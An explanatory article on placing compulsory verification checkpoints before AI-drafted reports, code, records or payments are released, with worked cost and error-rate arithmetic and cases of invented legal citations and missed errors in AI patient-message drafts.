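# Single Verification Checkpoints for AI-Generated Content Before Publication or Action

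## What a verification checkpoint is and what it replaces

A verification checkpoint is a check that can stop an item, and every item must go through it before anyone publishes, stores or acts on that item. With AI systems, the items are reports, summaries, computer code, database records, decisions, and instructions such as payment orders. Software now produces all of these faster than people can read them carefully, and a faulty one tends to look much like a sound one.

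A checkpoint has three defining properties. Every item goes through it, including urgent reports and reports whose authors have never made a mistake. It can stop an item, so a report that fails stays unpublished until someone fixes it or takes responsibility for overruling the check. And people can measure its reliability by counting how many faulty items it stops and how many it lets through.

Measurement is the easiest of these to overlook, because a check can look complete without it. Every paper at a refereed conference goes through peer review, and referees can reject any of them. Yet *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a count in which about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at two computer-science conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that an AI system had probably invented, which the referees did not notice.

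The applied mathematician Cook writes in *Automation and Validation* that an AI whose work is correct 90% of the time could be very valuable if there is a way to identify the other 10%. He favours formal proof where errors would be catastrophic, because a proof assistant (a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument) rejects an incorrect proof whether a person or an AI wrote it. No check that strong exists for a market report or a contract summary, so a checkpoint for these will let some errors through, and it matters how many.

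### Where the idea comes from

Inspection before sale is much older than computing. The American Society for Quality's *The History of Quality* starts with the medieval guilds, whose inspection committees put a special mark on flawless goods. The factory inspection department is a closer precedent for the verification checkpoint. In the late 19th century, Frederick Taylor's management methods raised output in American factories but lowered quality, so managers created inspection departments to keep defective products from reaching customers.

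During the Second World War, the US armed forces inspected virtually every unit of military equipment but struggled to find enough competent inspectors. They began to switch to sampling, in which an inspector tests a few units from a batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the result. Much of the theory came from Bell Telephone Laboratories. NIST's *How did Statistical Quality Control Begin?* recounts that Walter Shewhart sketched a control chart there in 1924, and that H.F. Dodge and H.G. Romig applied statistics to sampling inspection. Sampling doesn't quite fit the definition of a checkpoint, because inspectors check every batch but leave most of the units in it untested.

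Banks developed a similar check to prevent fraud as much as error. Under the two-person rule, which bankers call maker-checker or four eyes, one employee enters a payment and a different employee must approve it before any money moves. After several large banking losses, the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and bank supervisors, published its *Framework for the Evaluation of Internal Control Systems* (1998). The committee judged that effective internal controls would probably have averted the problems behind those losses, and that a lack of segregation of duties in particular had played a major role.

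American examiners still look for that separation. The FDIC's *Wire Transfers* (2024), a module from the US deposit insurer, has examiners consider whether different people set up access rights, originate payment orders and approve them. *Wire Transfer Internal Controls*, from the credit-union regulator NCUA, allows an institution with few staff to have a board member approve the transfer. The rule seems to depend more on the approver being a different person than on the approver's skill.

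Data-entry offices that used punched cards checked each card by having a second operator retype it. The machine cut a notch in the card's edge only if the two versions matched. Software teams later automated the whole check. When a programmer submits a change, a server runs a set of tests, and if the team has made those tests compulsory, a failure keeps the change out of the release.

### Individual review and advisory checklists

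A checkpoint replaces individual review, in which an organisation leaves checking to the judgement of each author, user or reader. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), which develops a questionnaire on how people use AI, describes such checking as cross-referencing outside sources, consulting experts, looking up the cited references, and pausing before endorsing an output. These steps are sensible, but under individual review they are optional, so nothing stops an unchecked item from being published or acted on.

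Readers also repeat the work of verification. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, observes that an author structures an argument once, while each later reader who wants to verify it must reconstruct it. The effort of writing a plausible paper used to filter out some bad ones, and AI has weakened that filter without making verification comparably easier. Ma proposes a structured record of claims and evidence to make every later check easier. This differs from a checkpoint, but the two are compatible, and Ma's diagnosis supports either.

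Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, use the term "judgement burden" for the expertise and effort a learner needs to tell usable AI output from unusable output before learning from it. The burden is heaviest for those who know the subject least. They studied a first-year economics course at a UK university, where a lecturer used Google's NotebookLM to turn slides and readings into podcasts, question sheets and study guides. Before release, a tutor whom the students knew compared every item with the course documents, checking that definitions matched the slides and that the documents supported the quiz answers. If a draft was vague or off the point, the tutor revised the prompt or regenerated the section.

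One verifier estimated that producing and checking the materials for a cohort of 85 students took about 2.5 hours over five weeks. If each student had done the same work at the same speed, the class would have spent more than 200 hours on it.

The examination results were encouraging, but they do not isolate the value of the check. Dang and Nguyen compared the half of the course that had the materials with the half that did not, across two successive cohorts. The share of marks below the 60% boundary fell by 24.7 percentage points relative to what that comparison predicted. Average marks in the half with the materials barely moved, while those in the other half dropped. No group received the same materials unchecked, so the extra podcasts and quizzes might account for the whole effect, as Dang and Nguyen acknowledge. The study's firmer contribution is its account of the arrangement, in which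 one person checked on behalf of 85 people with modest and roughly known effort.

An advisory checklist is easy to mistake for a checkpoint because both may include the same questions, such as whether the references exist and the totals add up. The checklist may even help catch every fault, but someone can still publish the report without fixing them. If nobody does the checks, the report goes out anyway, whereas a checkpoint would hold it back. The same checklist becomes a checkpoint once the publishing system blocks reports that have not passed it.

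A checkpoint is not always better than a checklist. A conscientious editor with an optional list could well find more errors than a compulsory check that tests for the wrong things. But the organisation then depends on that editor being at work and choosing to use the list when a bad report arrives.

### Three release points

A checkpoint has to come before the release point, which is when an output begins to affect others. The release point can be publication, entry into a shared store, or the execution of an action.

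Suppose a research institute publishes 8 AI-drafted reports every working day. A faulty report does little harm in a drafts folder, but once it is on the website, readers quote it and copy its figures into their own work, and a later correction will reach only some of them.

Adding content to a shared store is less conspicuous. Suppose an AI system summarizes a supplier's contract in one paragraph, gets the notice period wrong, and saves the paragraph to a database used by the whole purchasing department. The paragraph stays inside the company, but colleagues may now consult it instead of the contract, and other AI systems that draw on the database may repeat the mistake. Ma calls the scientific counterpart "epistemic pollution", in which plausible but unreliable material builds up in preprint repositories, citation graphs and AI training data.

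Actions are the hardest to undo once executed. An AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps by itself, might pay an invoice. If the payment goes through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers, settlement is "immediate, final, and irrevocable", according to the FDIC module.

In August 2020, Citigroup made a costly mistaken transfer that involved no AI agent. Acting as agent for a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, the bank meant to send lenders $7.8 million in interest but instead paid off the entire $894 million loan, which was not due until 2023. Some creditors refused to return the money, and a court at first let them keep it. Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022) reports the appeal ruling that reversed that decision two years after the transfer. A check that stopped the payment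 would have spared Citigroup the lawsuit.

### One place, several tests

A single checkpoint is one place that all items pass on the way to a given release point, and it may contain any number of tests. For payment approval at a bank, for example, the FDIC module lists the second employee along with dollar limits, restrictions on the time of day and the beneficiary's country, and procedures for new beneficiaries. One payment order might have to pass all of these checks before any money moves.

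AI-written material can go through the same kind of stack of checks. *An AI Factory for Technology Education* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that writes technology guides and the messages that promote them. Its rules forbid unverified links and invented tools. A style filter checks every sentence for 24 documented failure patterns of machine prose. Each type of document has its own short checklist, and a separate 9-point list covers the whole pipeline. The material reaches a human gate only after these checks.

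Using several checks does not guarantee that they work. *AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling* (2026) sets out three layers for AI-drafted teaching content: automated detection, expert review and a permanent audit record. When the team ran the automated layer, it found no invalid references among 268, but only 5 of 10 chapters reached the required 70% for pedagogical progression. The paper takes these failures as evidence that the check measures the content and does not merely approve it. That is reasonable up to a point, since a check that has never failed anything offers little evidence that it works, but a count of failures leaves out any faults the script missed. The expert sign-off was fully specified, but there were not yet complete records of anyone carrying it out, so that layer was still partly a plan.

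### The basic error measures

The error rate is the share of items reaching the checkpoint that contain a serious error, meaning one that would lead a reader to a wrong conclusion, rather than a misspelt name. Suppose it is 2% for drafts at the imaginary institute. This rate doesn't depend on how well the checkpoint works, because it describes the drafts before they are checked.

The checkpoint stops 80% of faulty items (its catch rate) and wrongly stops 5% of sound items (its false alarm rate). Both rates apply to the checkpoint as a whole, however many tests it contains. In a year of 250 working days, the institute drafts 2,000 reports, which divide as follows.

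| | Stopped | Published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reports | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Sound reports | 98 | 1,862 | 1,960 |
| All reports | 130 | 1,870 | 2,000 |

The checkpoint stops 5% of sound reports and 80% of faulty ones, but sound reports are so much more common that false alarms outnumber real catches by three to one. An editor who opens a stopped report will find a serious error about one time in four, and may start to suspect that the checkpoint is broken when it is working as specified.

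A single accuracy score would be misleading here. The checkpoint gives the right verdict on 1,894 of the 2,000 reports, or 94.7%. Passing every report would give the right verdict 98% of the time but catch no errors, so the catch rate and the false alarm rate have to be reported separately.

The catch rate is also harder to measure than it looks from the table. In Naito's general description of review, there are *V* items, each with a probability *p* of containing an error, and review detects an error with probability *d*. An institution then observes *Vpd* errors and misses *Vp*(1 − *d*), which are 32 and 8 for the institute. An editor can find the 32 in the log by separating them from the false alarms, but the 8 are recorded as passes and look the same as the other passes. To estimate the catch rate, the institute has to slip in drafts with known errors or pay someone to re-examine a sample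 of published reports far more thoroughly than the checkpoint did.

All of these figures apply only if every report goes through the checkpoint. A bypass is any route by which an item reaches its release point without a check. Security engineers call the absence of such routes complete mediation. At the institute, a colleague with the website password might publish a report unchecked to meet a deadline.

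If one report in ten goes out that way, and those reports are no worse than the rest, 4 of the year's 40 faulty reports skip the checkpoint. The checkpoint stops 80% of the other 36, or about 29, so the institute publishes about 11 faulty reports instead of 8. The checkpoint then stops 72% of all faulty reports, which is the catch rate multiplied by the share of reports that go through it (0.8 × 0.9). Reports that skip the check because someone was in a hurry are probably worse than average, so the true figure may well be lower. The catch rate measured at the checkpoint would still be 80%, because it includes only the reports that were checked.

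## Judging how far individual review can be relied on

Individual review works only if the reviewer notices what is wrong with an AI draft. Some people never check, while others check, miss the error and release the draft in good faith. A stricter duty to check may get the first group to review their drafts, but it does much less for the second, who believe they already have.

### Why readers miss errors in mostly correct text

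Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's answer more than its record justifies. A doctor who reads a patient's message without an AI draft beside it has to work out what might be wrong. If she is given a finished reply, she may check only whether it sounds reasonable, which is easier but can miss a wrong diagnosis.

Attention also fades when people watch for something that seldom happens, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. At the imaginary institute's error rate of 2%, an editor who reads all 8 of the day's reports sees a faulty one about every six working days. If she notices one faulty report in three, she finds an error about once every 19 working days, and the error rate looks like 0.7% to her. Because she misses the others, the AI looks more accurate than it is, which gives her a reason to read the next report less closely.

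A more accurate AI model makes the editor's job harder. If the error rate fell to 0.5%, she would find an error about once in 75 working days and might reasonably stop expecting any. Even if she then caught nothing, the share of the institute's drafts that were faulty and got past her would fall from 1.3% to 0.5%. Readers would be better off, but the whole gain would come from the model, and the editor would spend the same hours reading for no benefit.

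Fluent text makes individual review less reliable because it looks the same whether it is right or wrong. In The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who tracks invented citations in court, explains that legal citations all follow one format, which an AI model can easily imitate, and that no lawyer knows every past case. A lawyer therefore has to look up a citation to find out whether it is real.

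Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter argued in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024 that clinicians' vigilance is too limited to serve as the safeguard against AI errors. Hospitals were then starting to use AI to draft replies to patients. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* reports that 7% of AI-written replies were judged unsafe if left unedited, and it recommends keeping a "doctor in the loop". Whether that is enough depends on how many of the unsafe replies the doctor notices. The same question applies to programmers who review AI-written code and people who approve an AI agent's actions.

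### Twenty doctors and eighteen drafts

Biro and colleagues tested individual review in primary care in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they recruited 20 practising doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area and gave each of them 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to review, edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained significant errors. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

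In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each of the 20 doctors missed, on average, two-thirds of the four faulty AI-generated drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only five flagged the one involving a child with ketoacidosis.

Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four doctors per draft made edits but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as a sign of careful review would have credited those doctors with a successful check.

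The doctors' own opinions would have been no better as a guide. In the survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use, but they could not take into account the errors they had missed.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors relaxed because most of the drafts were sound. If so, doctors could miss a larger share of errors in ordinary practice, where faulty drafts may be rarer. More than a fifth of the drafts in the exercise were faulty, about three times the share that the Mass General Brigham investigators judged unsafe. The two groups may have used different standards, so any figure that combines their results is rough. But if a clinic's doctors reviewed 1,000 drafts, 70 of them unsafe, and caught one third of the unsafe ones, about 47 unsafe replies would reach patients.

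This experiment provides only limited evidence. With 20 participants, a miss rate of 13 in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 41% to 85%, though even 41% would be worrying for a missed blood clot. The patients were fictitious, and a doctor might take more care over a real child, or less care at the end of a long clinic. All 20 doctors also worked from AI drafts, so the experiment did not measure how many mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves. Automation bias is a plausible explanation for the missed errors, but the experiment did not isolate it.

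Medical staff appear less passive in records from real use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) analyzed audit logs for 75 health professionals at a large New York health system. They used only 19.4% of the AI drafts, so they were not approving drafts automatically. They may have rejected the bad drafts or found it quicker to write their own replies. The logs do not show how many faulty drafts got through.

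### A law firm with a policy and a review

A medical simulation does not show what happens when an organisation both trains its staff to distrust AI output and has them review it. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) described such a case in unusual detail in a letter to a New York bankruptcy judge. On 9 April 2026 the firm, which represented the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, filed an emergency motion that contained AI-invented material. The opposing counsel, Boies Schiller Flexner, pointed out the problem. Andrew Dietderich, the partner in charge, learned of it a week after the filing and wrote to the judge two days later.

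The firm requires lawyers to complete two training modules before they get access to generative AI tools, and it tracks whether they have. In the training, the firm tells them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual requires them to independently check every citation they receive from an AI program. According to the letter, the people who prepared the motion did not follow the AI policy. The firm's general citation review then missed the AI errors, along with others that seem to have come from manual slips.

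A schedule attached to the letter corrects 21 paragraphs of the motion. Some corrections change a single page number, while others alter the words of a quotation or the volume, page and year of a case. The schedule does not separate the AI errors from the human ones, so readers cannot calculate from it how many of each the review missed.

The letter is the firm's own account, addressed to a judge who could punish the firm, so Dietderich had good reason to stress the policies. The admission that a review failed is more credible because it reflected badly on the firm.

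The training requirement was the only precaution in the letter that could clearly block anything. It kept untrained lawyers from using the AI tools, but it could not stop a finished motion from being filed. A checkpoint before filing would have helped only if it worked better than the firm's existing review. Making that review compulsory would have changed nothing, because the review did take place and did not stop the motion.

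Courts have a second check that most organisations lack, because opposing lawyers have the skill to find a false citation and a strong motive to look for one. Nobody is paid to challenge a market report or an internal contract summary in this way. Even in court, the check can come too late. Part of the Prince motion asked the judge for emergency orders without prior notice to the other side, and a judge can grant such a request before any opponent has read it.

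### Rules that add a duty but no check

Courts have responded to such cases mainly by reminding the person who signs a document to check it, and by punishing those who don't. For example, Florida recently amended Rule 2.515 to require filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", as quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The lawyer now makes an explicit promise, but the rule still relies on that same lawyer to check the citations. Even if a court clerk refused every filing that lacked the promise, no one else would be checking them.

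Federal appeal courts have taken different views of such certificates, according to Vaquill, which sells access to legal data. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for AI use and decided against it. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on one firm whose lawyers had filed false citations. It also fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before the court for six months.

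In November 2026, the President of the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years from representing applicants. Her submissions cited cases that did not exist and invented paragraphs in genuine judgments. According to the court's *Romanian lawyer barred for two years from representing applicants* (2026), even a cursory search of HUDOC, its public case-law database, would have exposed many of the errors. The judges concluded that she had not checked some of the references at all.

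Her case is the best argument for duties and penalties. She skipped an easy check, and a lawyer who expects a two-year ban for doing so has a strong reason to spend an afternoon searching HUDOC. Such rules also require almost nothing of the court and delay no honest filing. But the court owned the database that would have revealed the errors, and it still relied on each lawyer to search it.

The threat of punishment has less effect on someone who thinks the draft is already correct. The Straits Times describes a Louisiana lawyer who used the chatbot Claude to write a brief. Individual review worked at first, when a law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer then asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it, believing it was accurate. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented, fined the lawyer $1,000 and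 sent him on a three-hour course. The clerk could find errors but had no power to hold back the brief until someone checked it again.

Penalties also depend partly on what lawyers do after they are caught. The legal analyst Adam Feldman reviewed 100 recent American cases, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *After the Hallucination* (2026) reproduces his main results. Nearly every highly important error brought serious consequences, but these were markedly less common when the lawyer promptly admitted the mistake. Lawyers who admit mistakes quickly may also have made more forgivable ones, so candour may not explain the difference. Courts have good reasons to encourage confession, but a lawyer can confess only after the false citation has reached the judge.

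Many offenders face little or no penalty. Vaquill counted 587 American entries in Charlotin's database that involved a lawyer, and 116 of them, about one in five, recorded a professional sanction. Where an entry gave a sum of money, the median was $3,000. Recorded outcomes suggest that Canadian courts are milder. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that 77% of the Canadian proceedings in one review ended with a warning or no recorded sanction. People representing themselves, who have no licence to lose, accounted for 83% of the decisions.

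Courts also cannot assume that the next person to read a document will be more careful. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge in Mississippi who issued a restraining order containing a non-existent appeal decision, made-up excerpts of legislation and statements from fictitious people. The court explained that a law clerk had used an AI tool and that the draft should never have gone onto the docket. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction in the case and ordered a different judge to take over. The original judge had issued the order despite having at least as much responsibility for accuracy as any lawyer who files a brief.

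### What the count of court cases can show

A few public humiliations have not stopped lawyers from citing cases invented by AI, though many people hoped they would. In June 2023 a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm in *Mata v. Avianca*, after they cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The programmer Simon Willison guessed at the time that the story would spread widely and keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that guess naive.

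His post pointed readers to *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database that Charlotin started in April 2025. It is now the standard source, though people often misread it. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Some entries record only a warning. The database does not cover false citations that nobody noticed, or those that a judge noticed but chose not to write about.

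The database held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Eleven months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) had put the total at about 712. The total has more than tripled since, but a running total rises even when new cases slow down, so the number of new cases is more informative.

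New cases appear to be declining. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) uses the same database to argue that the problem is accelerating, because American courts had 574 cases in the first half of 2026 and 526 in all of 2025. Both can be right, since quarterly counts can fall from a peak and still be far above the previous year's. In Canada, a separate database recorded 104 decisions in 2025 and 146 in the first nine months of 2026.

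Some of the apparent decline may reflect delays in adding cases to the database. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. The database held only about 712 at the end of 2025, so Charlotin seems to have added some 230 older cases since then. If the recent quarters gain cases in the same way, the decline could shrink or disappear.

Suppose, though, that the quarterly figures were complete. They still could not show whether sanctions deter anyone, because the number of new cases is the product of several quantities:

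new cases = *F* × *e* × *r*

*F* is the number of court filings that people draft with AI, *e* is the share of those filings that contain invented material, and *r* is the share of faulty filings that someone catches, a court writes about, and Charlotin records. Sanctions are supposed to reduce *e*. The table gives made-up figures for a year before and a year after a severe new penalty.

| | Before | After |
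|---|---|---|
| Filings drafted with AI (*F*) | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Share with invented material (*e*) | 2% | 1% |
| Share of faulty filings that reach the database (*r*) | 10% | 10% |
| New cases | 200 | 300 |

In this example, the penalty halves the share of faulty filings, but the number of cases rises by half because far more people are using AI. Conversely, if AI models stop inventing whole cases and start misdescribing real ones, opponents will probably notice fewer of the errors, *r* will fall, and the database will show an improvement that has not happened.

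Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the recent decline, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. He may well be right about the tools. Better tools would reduce *e* even without any fines, which makes the effect of the fines harder to see.

Measuring deterrence requires looking at filings that nobody has complained about. A researcher could draw a random sample of Florida filings from before and after the new rule, look up every citation, and compare the change with the change in a state without such a rule. Complaints about an organisation's own reports are as ambiguous as Charlotin's count, so the organisation also needs to re-examine a sample of its reports.

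### What individual review does well

A good reviewer often knows things that the AI system was never given. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, which found that AI drafts often missed clinical context and needed a doctor's editing. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, said AI "can sound like a doctor but not think like one". A family doctor may remember that the patient asking about a sore leg has just come home from a long flight. Nobody can write a general test for such a fact, because its importance depends on the patient and the timing.

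Subject knowledge is just as hard to replace. Legal Reader cites an analysis by the firm LawDistrict of 3,609 errors in court documents, of which 53% were citations of nonexistent cases and 20% were false quotations. A patient person with access to a legal database could find most of those without understanding the argument. Another 26% misrepresented real cases, and noticing that requires reading the judgment and knowing enough law to see that it does not support the point. Some of the Romanian lawyer's citations were of this kind, leading to genuine judgments that contradicted her.

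Individual review also gives the organisation someone who can answer for the result. Dietderich took personal responsibility in his letter, telephoned his opponents to apologise and filed a corrected motion the same day. Feldman advises lawyers in that position to preserve the prompts and drafts, and to establish who drafted, reviewed and signed the document. None of this is possible unless someone's name is on it. Knowing they may have to explain an error probably makes some people more careful, although the court records don't show how many.

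After learning of the AI errors, the firm rechecked its other filings in the Prince case. It reported no further AI errors, but this time the reviewers found wrong paragraph numbers, a misquoted rule and one citation that confused two provisions. They now knew there were mistakes to find, unlike someone reading their eighth plausible draft of the day.

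## Working out whether a checkpoint is worth its cost

A checkpoint can catch more errors than individual review and still waste money, because the errors may cost less than the checking. Whether it is worth its cost depends mainly on how often the drafts are wrong and how much harm a published error does.

### What a checkpoint costs

Some of the cost is fixed. Someone has to write the tests, connect them to the publishing system and train the staff, then keep everything working as the AI model and the reports change. The imaginary institute would pay nearly the same for this whether it drafted 200 reports a year or 2,000.

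The check itself adds a cost to every report. Automated checks can be cheap. *VeriHarness* (2026), which describes an AI system for verifying work on long tasks, reports computing costs of $1.44 per task with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $3.92 with Claude Opus 4.8. A person usually costs more. Ten minutes of an editor's time at $60 an hour costs $10. Longer reports take more time because they contain more claims to check, as *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) points out.

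The AI system can save the editor some of that time if it shows where its answers came from. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, ran six kinds of financial document work through four AI models and asked how much of the output a person would have to review to keep remaining errors within 1%. When the models gave bare answers, the reviewer couldn't tell which to check first and had to check them all. When the models cited a source and stated their confidence for each answer, the share fell to 49%, because the reviewer could skip the most confident answers.

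Having the models re-read their work lowered the share only to 44%, and it took 2.3 times as long as producing answers alone. The error limit also failed in 4 of 20 set-ups, compared with 3 of 20 without re-reading. Ahuja is a single independent researcher who worked mostly with synthetic documents, which are tidier than real ones, so a firm should probably expect to review more than half.

The remaining costs depend on what the checkpoint does with each report. An editor has to repair every faulty report the checkpoint catches. When it stops a sound one, someone has to review the report and release it. The checkpoint also delays every report, and the delay grows when many arrive at once. A day's delay hardly matters for a background paper but could make a market report worthless.

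### Deming's all-or-none rule

The statistician W. Edwards Deming had a rule for when factories should inspect the parts they buy. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains it using *k*₁, the cost of inspecting one part, and *k*₂, the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a defective part. The factory should inspect every part if the fraction of defective parts is greater than *k*₁/*k*₂, and none if it is smaller.

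To see why, suppose that a fraction *p* of the parts is defective and the factory inspects a share *x* of them. For each part it buys, it spends on average *x*·*k*₁ on inspection and (1 − *x*)·*p*·*k*₂ on repairs caused by bad parts that it didn't inspect. It has to replace a bad part whenever it finds it, so the price of the replacement makes no difference. The total is

*p*·*k*₂ + *x*·(*k*₁ − *p*·*k*₂)

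If the expression in brackets is positive, each extra inspection raises the total cost, so the factory should set *x* to 0. If it is negative, each extra inspection saves money, so *x* should be 1. Inspecting half the parts minimizes the total cost only at the break-even point, where every choice costs the same.

One of Deming's examples is a television maker that tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. Only 0.015% of the circuits were defective, and repairing a set with a bad one cost $30. The company was spending 30 cents per circuit to avoid an average loss of less than half a cent, and with 60 circuits in each set it wasted nearly $18 per television. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for 25 cents, and a mistake cost $500 to correct later. Checking would break even if 0.05% of transactions had mistakes. The actual rate was 0.1%, so the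 store should have checked them all.

Checking every AI-drafted report is worth the cost when the error rate exceeds the cost of one check divided by the loss from one missed error. If a check costs $10 and a missed error costs $5,000, the break-even error rate is 0.2%.

Deming's derivation relies on conditions that a factory can meet more easily than a publisher. He assumed a single kind of part, a ready supply of replacements, and a final test that a product fails only if it has a bad part, and always fails if it does. This test reveals every defect inside the factory, where the accounts show what it cost. A published report has no such test. A wrong figure may mislead readers for years without anyone telling the institute, so the institute has to estimate the loss.

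That estimate is difficult even in manufacturing. In *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, Baudin (2017) accepts the logic of the rule but notes that most of the cost of accepting a defective part is damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. Deming himself thought it impossible, writing in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975) that "no dollar-value" can be placed on a customer's unhappiness and the resulting loss of future business.

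The rule also works only if the error rate is stable. Deming called this statistical control, meaning that results vary only at random around a steady level. Without it, he wrote, a manufacturer can make no rational prediction about costs. Even a factory that can skip inspection under the rule must therefore keep testing some parts to confirm that the supplier's quality has not changed.

Stability can be hard to achieve. Papadakis, a supervisor of quality systems in manufacturing, looked at several factory cases where the rule called for inspecting everything, and found that doing so saved money. Deming wanted to improve the process until inspection could stop, but several of these factories never reached that point.

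This assumption is less likely to hold for AI drafts, because their error rate depends heavily on the task. In Ahuja's tests, the models extracted fixed fields from fund documents without error, but were right only about 80% of the time when reconciling account balances. One model scored 93% across all the work and 32% on reconciliation. An organisation that applied the rule to that model's overall error rate would be using a figure that was wrong for almost all of its actual work. The rate can also change suddenly when the supplier updates the model or someone rewrites the prompt.

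### Allowing for a check that makes mistakes

Deming's rule assumes an inspector who never errs. The institute's checkpoint misses a fifth of faulty reports and stops some sound ones, so the calculation needs a few more terms:

- *p* is the error rate, *s* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate.
- *L* is the loss from publishing a faulty report, including any later correction.
- *R* is the cost of repairing a faulty report before publication.
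- *c* is the cost of one check, and *D* the cost of delaying one report.
- *W* is the cost of wrongly stopping a sound report.

Without a checkpoint, the average report costs the institute *p*·*L* in losses. With one, the institute pays *c* + *D* on every report. It also pays *R* for the faulty reports it catches, *L* for those it misses, and *W* for each false alarm:

*c* + *D* + *p*·*s*·*R* + *p*·(1 − *s*)·*L* + (1 − *p*)·*f*·*W*

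The checkpoint pays when this total is less than *p*·*L*, which simplifies to

*p*·*s*·(*L* − *R*) > *c* + *D* + (1 − *p*)·*f*·*W*

The left side of the inequality is what the institute saves by catching errors, and the right side is what it spends to catch them. The inequality reduces to Deming's rule when the check is perfect and instant and repairs are free.

Suppose the institute's error rate is 2%, its catch rate 80% and its false alarm rate 5%, as before. A check costs $10, delay $5, a repair $50 and a wrong stop $20. The table compares a published error that costs $5,000 with one that costs $200.

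| Per report | *L* = $5,000 | *L* = $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by catching errors | $79.20 | $2.40 |
| Cost of the check | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Cost of delay | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Cost of false alarms | $0.98 | $0.98 |
| Net result | +$63.22 | −$13.58 |
| Break-even error rate | 0.4% | 13.2% |

At $5,000 per error, the checkpoint saves about $63 a report, or roughly $126,000 over the year's 2,000 reports. That is the most the institute should pay each year for building and upkeep. If these came to $40,000, the institute would need to draft at least 633 reports a year to recover the money. At $200 per error, the checkpoint loses money on every report, so drafting more would increase the loss.

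The example also shows that a rough estimate of *L* can be enough. At a 2% error rate, the checkpoint breaks even when a published error costs about $1,050, so the institute only needs to know whether the true figure is clearly above that, not whether it is $4,000 or $6,000.

The institute's own experience may be a poor guide, though, because rare disasters can account for most of the average loss. If 99 published errors in 100 did no harm and the other cost $500,000, the average would still be $5,000. With 40 faulty drafts a year and no checkpoint, the institute would suffer such a loss about once every two and a half years. A manager who looked only at a year without one might well conclude that a checkpoint wasn't needed.

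Better AI drafts also make the checkpoint less valuable. If the error rate fell to 1%, the saving would drop from $63 to about $24 a report, and at 0.5% it would be less than $4. The institute could then remove the checkpoint, provided it kept testing a sample to make sure the error rate stayed low. Deming would have preferred improving the drafts, since he called inspection and rework "always costly and unsatisfactory" and wanted managers to fix the process that produced the defects.

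The same arithmetic applies to improving the checkpoint. For AI pipelines, in which each step works on the previous step's output, *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives the rule that a stronger check is worth buying only if its extra cost is no more than the extra loss it prevents. For the institute, raising the catch rate from 80% to 90% would be worth $9.90 a report, so a second editor who needed ten more minutes would cost slightly too much.

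In that model, a check removes only the errors that a step receives, and the step can still add new ones. If the institute's staff often mislabelled charts after the check, even a perfect checkpoint would leave those mistakes in the published reports.

The inequality can also undervalue a check on a shared store because it counts each error only once, while errors accumulate in a long chain where every item builds on the last. Suppose each step introduces a new error 2% of the time. If a check removes 80% of inherited errors, the pipeline model implies that about 2.5% of the output will be wrong in the long run. Without a check, that share approaches 100% because nothing removes inherited errors.

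### When some reports are riskier than others

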